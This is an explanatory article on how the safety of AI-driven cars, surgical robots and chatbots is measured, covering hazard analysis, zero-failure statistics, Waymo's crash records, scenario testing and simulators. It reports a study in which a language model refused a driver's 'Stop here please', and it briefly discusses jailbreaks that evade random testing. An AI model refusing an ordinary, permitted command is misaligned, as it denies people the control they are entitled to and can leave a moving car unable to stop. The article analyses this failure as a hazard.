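Chatbot developers' harm lists, such as the 16 areas in Anthropic's tests, classify requests and replies mainly by their content. With a car or surgical robot, the hazard depends on what the machine is doing and what is around it. The command "move left" contains nothing that a filter for violent or illegal content would block, but it could kill a cyclist if a car carries it out at the wrong moment.

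*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a language model interprets driving commands. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, used Talk2Drive, an existing open-source system. One program turns the driver's speech into text, a language model interprets the text, and the system converts the result into a command for the vehicle. For each of four models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking.

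| Model | Average response time | Slowest response | Distance travelled at 50 km/h during the slowest response | Agreement with Talk2Drive's keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105 s | 1.5 km | 19 of 30 |

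In one intersection test, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. An over-refusal like this is cautious and merely annoying in a chat window, but in a moving car it means the car doesn't stop. An STPA team would list it in the first row of the table, as a failure to act when action is needed.

Some other errors began before the language model received the command. During the Claude test, the driver asked the car to slow down and move right. The speech program produced no text, but the system still selected a lane change to the left. A safer design would take no new action without a readable command, though that could also be dangerous if the driver had said "stop".

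The agreement scores do not measure how often the models were right. Talk2Drive's keyword rules turn "Please speed up" into a left lane change, so a model could agree with the rules and still do something the driver had not asked for. The comparison between models is also rough, because the researchers spoke the commands again for each model and the speech recognition program made different mistakes. Feakins and colleagues present the study as evidence that these failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

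All four models also have newer successors, so the results are poor evidence about what current models would do. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one that refused to stop, dates from 2023, and the other three date from late 2025. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their timings don't support such a broad conclusion, because they completed the test with only one such model, in one configuration. A three-second delay may also be acceptable when the driver wants to leave a car park, but not when a child runs into the road.

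A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model usually has little control over its training, so it may have to deal with these hazards elsewhere in the vehicle. For example, it could send the command "stop" to a simple program that does not depend on the language model. Chatbot developers can use the same kind of analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI systems and argues that drawing a control diagram before release would also help a developer respond faster to a serious incident.

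## Deciding how safe is safe enough and how much evidence that takes

Once engineers have listed the hazards, someone has to decide how much risk can remain when the machine goes into service. Engineers call this limit the acceptance criterion. They should set it before testing, because a company that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can usually find one that it passes.

### Five possible thresholds

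| Threshold | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average driver | Less harm per mile than people cause now | The average includes drunk and distracted drivers |
| Equal to a competent and careful driver | The car avoids crashes that a good driver would avoid | Nobody knows the crash rate of such drivers |
| No new kind of victim | No group faces more risk than before | Small groups produce little data |
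| As low as reasonably practicable | The company takes every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to its benefit | A large risk can remain if it is expensive to reduce |
| Benefit outweighs risk for the patient | The patient can expect to gain more than they risk | The answer depends on the patient and the alternatives |

In 2017 a German government ethics commission advised that automated driving was justifiable only if it promised less harm than human driving. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen report in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the German car industry has used it as a guide since then. They doubt that a small improvement would satisfy the public. They cite a 2018 study which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance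 might require cars a hundred times as safe.

The legal standard of a competent and careful driver demands more than average driving, but it is hard to quantify. Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

The "as low as reasonably practicable" test comes from British workplace safety law. Suppose fitting a $200 sensor to each of 10,000 cars would prevent one death. The sensors would cost $2 million, and American transport officials value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The company should therefore fit them, even if its cars already crash far less often than human drivers do.

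Surgical robots need a different comparison because the patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit and can refuse the operation. A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi has not agreed to the risk and may never have used the service. In surgery, a 1% risk of serious bleeding may be acceptable when removing a cancer that would otherwise be fatal, but not in a hair transplant. If surgeons can already do an operation safely by hand, a robot has to provide a further benefit to the patient, such as a faster recovery.

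### Is a lower total enough?

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should cause less harm overall, but argue that a lower total is not enough. In one of their hypothetical cases, the cars halve road deaths, but everyone they kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Few people would accept either result, because the first shifts the danger onto children and the second involves driving that would count as negligent in a human.

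A low overall death rate also doesn't prove that the computer drives well. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with a death rate 10% below the human average, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. The same car is more dangerous when the computer drives than when a person does, so the company could save more lives by selling cars with the automatic braking but without the computer driver.

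People who judge safety by lives saved reply that delaying automated cars also leads to deaths. In modelling described in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American policy institute RAND found that introducing the cars when they are slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

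The company could release the cars and also fix the stop-sign fault, so that case does not require a choice between these views. The choice is harder when nobody can remove the extra danger. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Someone who counts only lives would accept the car because 900 fewer people die. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more harm than before, which would rule the car out. More data cannot settle this disagreement because it is about fairness.

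But the argument for early release also depends on the cars driving better than people, which somebody has to measure.

### What a record with no failures can prove

The arithmetic for a persistent attacker on a chatbot also applies to a machine that passes repeated tests. If the machine has a probability *p* of failing each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see such a run can work backward from this formula to put an upper limit on *p*.

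A record with no failures never proves that *p* is zero, because a machine with a small *p* can be lucky. Testers therefore look for the highest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the record. By convention, they reject any value of *p* that would have given the machine less than a 5% chance of such a clean run. The limit is the value at which the chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

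*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* is about 3.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

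### Deaths per mile

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. It used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. At the 2024 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement falls to about 250 million miles.

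A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a stricter benchmark would also raise it. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If the benchmark excluded those deaths but kept the same mileage, the fleet would need roughly 465 million miles without a death. This figure is rough because a proper comparison would also exclude the miles that drunk people drive.

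Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for individual components, would cut the requirement to about 64 million miles. But a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then have an even chance of passing.

Measuring a fleet's death rate takes far longer than putting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the average human death rate would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%. By then it would have killed about 96 people. With their method, a fleet that truly caused 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need about 22 billion miles before researchers could expect to show the difference.

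This is a serious problem for a policy of releasing cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, because nobody can confirm a slight reduction in deaths before release. Regulators would have to rely partly on more common events, such as injuries. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. However, Koopman and Widen question how accurately minor crashes can predict deaths. A car could avoid most minor crashes at junctions and still make a rare mistake at high speed that kills someone.

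### Injuries per operation

In surgery each operation is a trial, so there are fewer trials and each costs more. In 2025 a research robot operated on eight gallbladders from dead pigs without a failure. With so few trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 31%, though the true rate may be far lower.

One of the most feared mistakes in gallbladder surgery is cutting or burning the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Published rates for human surgeons are usually a few injuries per 1,000 operations, depending on what the researchers count as an injury. To show that a robot's rate is below 0.3%, a company would need about 1,000 operations in a row without an injury, or about 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%.

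A robot that is safer than the threshold requires could still fail this test. If its true injury rate were 0.1%, a third of the 0.3% threshold, it would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A company that expects an occasional injury should plan a larger study and state beforehand how many injuries it will allow. If it allows one, it would need about 1,580 operations to show a rate below 0.3%.

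The patients must also be the kind the robot will treat after release. A thousand planned operations on otherwise healthy people would provide little evidence about the robot's safety in emergency surgery on badly inflamed gallbladders, where the anatomy is harder to recognise.

### Ten thousand harmless replies

If a chatbot gives harmless replies to 10,000 prompts, the formula puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.03%. This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts.

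Suppose the testers sample prompts at random from ordinary conversations, and one message in a million contains a jailbreak that always works. Their sample would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Their result would be correct for ordinary users, but an attacker who knows the jailbreak would succeed every time.

The prompts also have to be independent. If testers write 100 prompts and reword each one 100 times, and the model treats all the versions of a prompt alike, they have in effect run only 100 trials. The upper limit is then about 3%, not 0.03%. On a service that answered a billion such prompts a day, even a true rate of 0.03% would produce 300,000 harmful replies daily.

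Car companies have a milder version of this problem, because past miles in a city are a fair guide to the next miles there if the roads, weather and software stay much the same. But a company can't use a death-free record on the wide streets of Phoenix to estimate an upper limit on the death rate in San Francisco.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless crashes with matching mileage. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. These were still its latest figures in late November. Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault.

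| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |

The counts in the table follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of how many crashes it avoided. The 95% reduction is imprecise because it rests on about three crashes. If the benchmark is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% over more than 220 million miles, so the extra miles changed little.

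The record also bears on Koopman and Widen's worry about shifting harm onto other people. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, compared with 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The smallest clear improvement was in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and they made up nearly half of its injury crashes.

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not meet their test, which required miles with no deaths and used a national death rate that includes motorways and country roads. Even deciding which deaths to count can be hard. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after, according to police, another car hit him and knocked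 him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's method includes such a crash regardless of fault, but the June figures end before it happened and do not cover Dallas.

### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways, where it has driven relatively little. It then makes three adjustments.

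The first is to count vehicles instead of crashes. Police-recorded crashes in the US involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it has to count human-driven vehicles the same way. If it divided the number of human crashes by the miles all vehicles drive, human drivers would look almost twice as safe as they are.

Waymo also corrects its benchmark for all injuries to account for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo does not apply this correction to its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries. Without the correction, the benchmark for all injuries would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

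The last adjustment is for location. Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so Waymo weights its benchmarks towards the areas where its taxis drive most. These benchmarks differ far more between cities than Waymo's own crash rates do.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
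| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

### What other researchers find

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the descriptions that companies had filed with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles, only 22% met or might have met that test.

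Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The injury result is close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, although the methods and years differed. Results varied by city, with Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The result for cyclists was inconclusive because it was based on three crashes.

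Human benchmarks can vary widely even for the same city. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated a rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Waymo also gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes. The evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

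Insurance claims offer another check, because they don't depend on the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. Other people made nine claims against Waymo for damaged property and two for injuries, which was 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers in newer cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come mainly from having newer cars. The study is not fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

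A second paper by Jang, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), looks at the mix of crashes instead of the rate, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, another vehicle usually hit the driverless one. Driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. This pattern doesn't show how often driverless vehicles crash, but it fits the other results.

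Nobody can yet make the same comparison for every company. Teoh and colleagues calculated rates only for Waymo because other operators publish little or no mileage data and no national rule requires them to. Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, after the period they studied. A fair crash rate for it would also require driverless miles by city, counted separately from miles with a human supervisor.

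### Problems with matching and reporting

Some differences between Waymo's driving and everyone else's remain after these adjustments. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot match the two by time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues think this is a fair comparison with how people actually drive, but say a lower crash rate does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

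Another difficulty is that a human-driven car always has someone inside who could be hurt, while about half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' comparison were empty. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Among driverless vehicles with people inside, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes are also 82% below the benchmark.

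Waymo's taxis also look safer per mile than per journey because many of their miles are empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If half of all its miles were empty, its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger, still well below the benchmark of 3.77. Human taxi drivers also drive empty miles between fares, but people who drive themselves to work do not.

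Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing hit the Waymo, the crash would not count. Waymo excludes such crashes because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it could hide a hazard if driverless cars provoke dangerous manoeuvres more often than human drivers do.

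Researchers also depend on crash descriptions written by the companies. Jang used an AI model to read them and checked its answers against other fields in the federal reports. In 26 crashes, the point of contact showed that the driverless vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. He also found that some descriptions left out injuries or airbag deployments recorded elsewhere in the same report. A study based mainly on these descriptions could miss serious crashes or underestimate how often the driverless vehicle hit another vehicle.

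### Why old miles only partly support new software

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software, and a new version may behave differently. An update that makes the car less hesitant at junctions could reduce rear-end crashes but cause more collisions with cyclists. Jang therefore treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly.

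Miles driven on older software still provide some evidence. If an update changes only how the car parks, most of what the company learned about its braking should still apply. Insurers handle partly relevant data with a credibility weight, the share of an estimate that comes from a group's own record. The rest comes from a wider average. In Jang's analysis of 116 million Waymo miles, the weights for individual cities were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even with all software versions combined, more than half of each city's estimate came from the wider average.

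A new release takes time to build a safety record of its own. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, roughly 17 million a month. If a new version ran on the whole fleet for a month without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes would be about 0.18 per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.21. One such crash would raise the limit to about 0.28, above the benchmark. To meet Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths, the same version would have to run for about 16 months without a death, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Waymo therefore judges each release against separate criteria before deployment, then uses its crash record to check whether that process works.

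The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is less true of a fleet than of human drivers. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, could affect hundreds of identical cars at once. A fleet could drive for months without a serious crash and then have several in one afternoon.

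## Testing before release: simulation, track, tissue and patients

Crash records come too late to help a company decide whether to release new software. Before release, most evidence about a car or surgical robot comes from stand-ins for the real setting, such as a simulated street, a mannequin on a test track or an organ from a dead pig. Testing with these is safer and cheaper than testing in real traffic or on real patients, but each leaves out some features of the real setting.

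### From a recorded drive to a driverless taxi

Testing usually starts with recordings. People drive test cars around a city while sensors record the traffic, and engineers later run new software on the recordings to see what it would have done. This lets them test the software over a huge distance and find situations that the old software handled better than the new.

The recorded road users cannot react, however. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, a van recorded behind it keeps going and passes through the simulated car. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing the simulated van responds, but engineers have to model how van drivers behave.

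Engineers also turn events into scenarios that they can vary. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) uses three levels of detail defined by the German research project PEGASUS.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional: a description in words | A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked lorry |
| Logical: a range for each quantity | The pedestrian appears 10 to 40 m ahead, and the car is travelling at 20 to 50 km/h |
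| Concrete: one value for each quantity | The pedestrian appears 25 m ahead, and the car is travelling at 40 km/h |

A simulator can run thousands of versions of a scenario without endangering anyone, but it cannot run them all. If engineers tried ten values for each of six quantities, one scenario would need a million runs. So they choose values that represent the range, and may miss a dangerous combination that falls between the values they tested.

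On a test track, the car has real tyres, brakes and sensors, and a mannequin takes the place of the pedestrian. Track tests can show that the brakes respond more slowly than they did in simulation. However, the tests take time to set up, and the mannequin moves only as the testers planned.

Testing on public roads exposes the car to situations that engineers did not anticipate. A trained specialist sits at the wheel and takes over if the car seems about to make a mistake. This prevents crashes, but engineers must then simulate what the car would have done next. Only driverless testing shows how the car performs without a specialist to take over. It can also expose problems that a specialist would have solved without much thought, such as a passenger leaving a door open.

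Waymo (2020) describes starting with manual driving in each new area, then moving to automated driving with a specialist aboard, and then to driverless operation. The supervised stage can be long. By September 2020, the company's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads in automated mode, but only 74,000 of those miles, less than 0.4%, were driverless.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

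*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public account of scenario testing for driverless taxis. It describes the tests Waymo ran before starting driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Every scenario begins with another road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to respond. Waymo tests sensor failures and other faults separately.

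The benchmark is Waymo's model of a sober, attentive driver, whose reaction time comes from data on human drivers:

reaction time = *a* + *b* × (time the surprising event takes to develop)

A driver reacts faster to a car that suddenly swerves than to one that drifts slowly out of its lane. Waymo uses a smaller *a* when the conflict involves a pedestrian or cyclist, so the software has to match a driver who reacts faster.

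The model then simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo keeps whichever result is best, though a human driver would have to guess which to choose. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it drove the vehicle that had to respond.

Waymo tested more than 13,000 scenarios, of which 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists and the rest involved other vehicles. Engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in every group. A collision counted as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury was at least 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

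The scenarios also had to be the right difficulty, because a scenario in which every driver avoids a collision, or none can, does not separate good driving from bad. Engineers varied the model driver's reaction time and checked whether its collision rate in each group of scenarios changed by a statistically significant amount. If it did not, they added scenarios to that group.

Waymo needed new test scenarios when it moved from the suburbs of Phoenix to denser areas. Its test cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians there, and crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. Engineers added cases such as a pedestrian breaking away from a crowd and somebody jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry. They also ran the whole set again in simulated light fog.

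Waymo's software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish the scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed easily or narrowly. Scoring scenarios in groups can also hide a weakness. One group combines vehicles turning left, turning right and driving straight across the car's path, so good results in two of these could make up for a poor result in the third. The scores would not predict a crash rate either, because Waymo does not weight scenarios by how often they happen.

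Myers and Saigol have two objections to judging a car against a model driver. Building the model and proving that it is good is almost as hard as judging the car. And if a car must match the model in every scenario, developers may have to copy the way it drives. Waymo largely avoids the second problem by judging scenarios in groups, so its software can do worse than the model in one scenario and better in another. The first problem remains, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of their model depend on expert judgement.

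### When developers know the test

A fixed set of scenarios lets Waymo compare one software release with the next. The company can also test individual changes against the set during development, which helps engineers catch mistakes early. But they may then tune the software to those 13,000 scenarios without making it safer in other situations. Chatbot developers face the same risk when they retest with old jailbreaks.

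One defence is to keep adding events from the road. Waymo reviewed 419 events in which a specialist had taken over and the simulator predicted that the car would otherwise have been in a collision that someone else started. The scenario set did not cover 106 of them (25%). Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways that the engineers had not included. Kusano and colleagues point out that the set already covered most of the events, but a quarter is a large share to miss after more than a decade of road testing, and a good reason not to rely on the scenario set alone.

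Another defence is to hold back some scenarios until the developers have finished. Companies can also use a program to search for new situations in which the car fails, although scores from different searches are hard to compare.

Someone also has to examine the behaviour that produced the scores. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new Waymo release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and, since the scenario group still passed, changed nothing. An engineer who looked only at the collision count might have restored the riskier behaviour.

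### How engineers check a simulator

A simulator can misrepresent the car, its sensors or other people. If its simulated cameras always show pedestrians clearly, software that fails in glare will pass. Engineers therefore run the same scenario in the simulator and on a track, and compare measurements such as when the car detected the pedestrian, when it started braking and where it stopped.

Waymo reduces the problem by feeding its simulator mostly with sensor recordings from a test track. Staging near-crashes is dangerous, so the company used STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier, to plan the work. Drivers rehearse with only one vehicle moving at a time and mark lines that nobody may cross. Engineers can later change the recorded speeds and positions to make the conflict more urgent. They create scenarios entirely by computer when a track test would be too dangerous or would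 need something the track lacks, such as a tram.

A simulator that ignored computing delays would make the software appear to react faster than it does on the road. Waymo therefore sets the simulated processing time for each part of the software at the 95th percentile of that part's processing times in real cars.

Before launching each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, so the simulator does not overstate how well the car slows down.

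These checks make it less likely that the simulator overstates the car's safety, but the 70 scenarios are only about 0.5% of the full set. They use only soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, because the car may hit them. Conflicts with other vehicles, which make up more than half of the full set, are therefore not checked on the track. Matching totals can also hide errors. If the simulator predicts five collisions and the track tests produce five, the collisions may have happened in different scenarios.

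Waymo also ran the full evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of comparisons between runs, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. The simulator's results are therefore consistent, but this test doesn't show whether they are accurate.

### What the rules ask about simulators

Under the 2022 text of the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, a manufacturer must state what its simulator is for, list the scenarios used to check it, and explain why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable. It must put all this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority can audit the handbook and can also order physical tests.

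Manufacturers must estimate the simulator's uncertainty and add safety margins where necessary. Suppose a simulated car stops 0.5 m short of a pedestrian, but the simulator's stopping distances can be wrong by 0.8 m. The real car might hit the pedestrian, so the manufacturer should not count this run as a pass.

Two weeks before the June 2026 vote on the UN rules, a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs sought to add a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the programs that work with it). Authorities may also use simulation for their own confirmatory tests. In April, the European Commission said in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs that these tests should stay within what the toolchain can do. For example, a simulator checked only in dry weather would be a poor choice for confirming that a car can brake on ice.

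In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, writes that under the draft, simulation quality should be in proportion to the risk, with no minimum level of realism. London thinks regulators avoided a fixed threshold because accuracy depends so much on how engineers configure a simulator. Two companies could therefore set very different tolerances and both argue that they comply. A UN working group is discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle rules, and GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels and safety margins among the issues the group has not settled.

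Manufacturers also have to show that their tests cover enough of the ODD. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require a method, a measure and a target for coverage, and a combined assessment of simulation, track and road results. Under these paragraphs, a large mileage total is not enough by itself. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in saying that miles driven do not count as evidence, since road testing is one of the three sources the regulation names.

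### Learned simulators

The 2022 tests covered roads with speed limits up to 30 mph, and Waymo now also drives on motorways. Soft dummy vehicles cannot always reproduce high-speed conflicts, so Kusano and colleagues expected motorway testing to need more computer-generated scenarios. They reported that Waymo was already using more simulated sensor data as the technology improved.

Newer simulators can learn to generate scenes, so engineers don't have to build them. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's model produces matching camera and laser-sensor data for situations its cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

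This could help with rare events, but simulations of those are also the hardest to check, because there may be no recording to compare them with. A generated lorry might look convincing but reflect laser light in a way that no real lorry does. If the driving software fails, engineers have to work out whether the cause is a dangerous weakness in the software or a mistake in the simulation. They may not check for simulation mistakes if the software passes.

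Learned simulators can also produce a different scene each time they run. The EU rules require manufacturers to be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, so a company would need to save enough information to recreate any run it uses as evidence.

### From the bench to the first patients

Developers of surgical robots also move through a series of stand-ins.

| Test subject | What it can reveal | What is missing |
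|---|---|---|
| Silicone or plastic model | Accuracy over many nearly identical runs | Bleeding and natural variation |
| Organ from a dead animal | How real tissue stretches, tears and holds a stitch | Blood flow and breathing |
| Human cadaver | Whether the instruments fit and reach human anatomy | Blood flow, breathing and healing |
| Live animal | Bleeding, movement and early healing | Human anatomy and most human diseases |
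| Patient | Whether the operation works in people | A safe way to fail |

Testing in patients often follows the IDEAL framework, which surgeons and research methodologists published in 2009. The letters stand for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. In the idea stage, a surgeon tries the operation on one or a few patients. During development, the team refines it on a few dozen patients and reports each change. In the exploration stage, more surgeons and hospitals take part, and researchers study how long surgeons take to learn the technique. Assessment compares the operation with current treatment, usually in a randomised trial, and long-term study looks for rare or late harms. A later version of the framework adds a stage for laboratory and animal tests.

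The order matters because a comparative trial can come too early or too late. If surgeons are still learning to use a robot, a trial may make it look worse than it would after they have practiced. But if the company waits until most surgeons prefer the robot, few of them may agree to assign patients at random. A software update halfway through a trial could also mean that the first and last patients had different treatments.

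### STAR and SRT-H

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported tests of the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitched together two ends of small bowel by keyhole surgery. They tested it first on artificial bowel and then on four live pigs. The robot generated stitching plans, a human operator chose one, and the robot carried it out while tracking how the tissue moved with the animal's breathing. Its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons working by hand or steering a robot.

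The pigs lived for a week after surgery, so the researchers could examine how the joins had healed. A test on dead bowel could have measured stitch spacing and the pressure at which the join leaked, but not whether it would heal. Four healthy animals are too few to reveal uncommon leaks, and the robot performed only the stitching.

The same university's SRT-H experiment used a more general method on a less realistic subject. *Robot performs 1st realistic surgery without human help* (2025) announced the results, which appeared in *Science Robotics* that July. On each of the eight pig gallbladders, the robot completed 17 steps to grip, clip and cut the duct and artery.

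SRT-H has two learned models. One uses the camera images to select an instruction in ordinary language, such as placing the next clip or moving a gripper that has missed. The other turns that instruction and the images into movements. Both learned from human demonstrations on other pig gallbladders.

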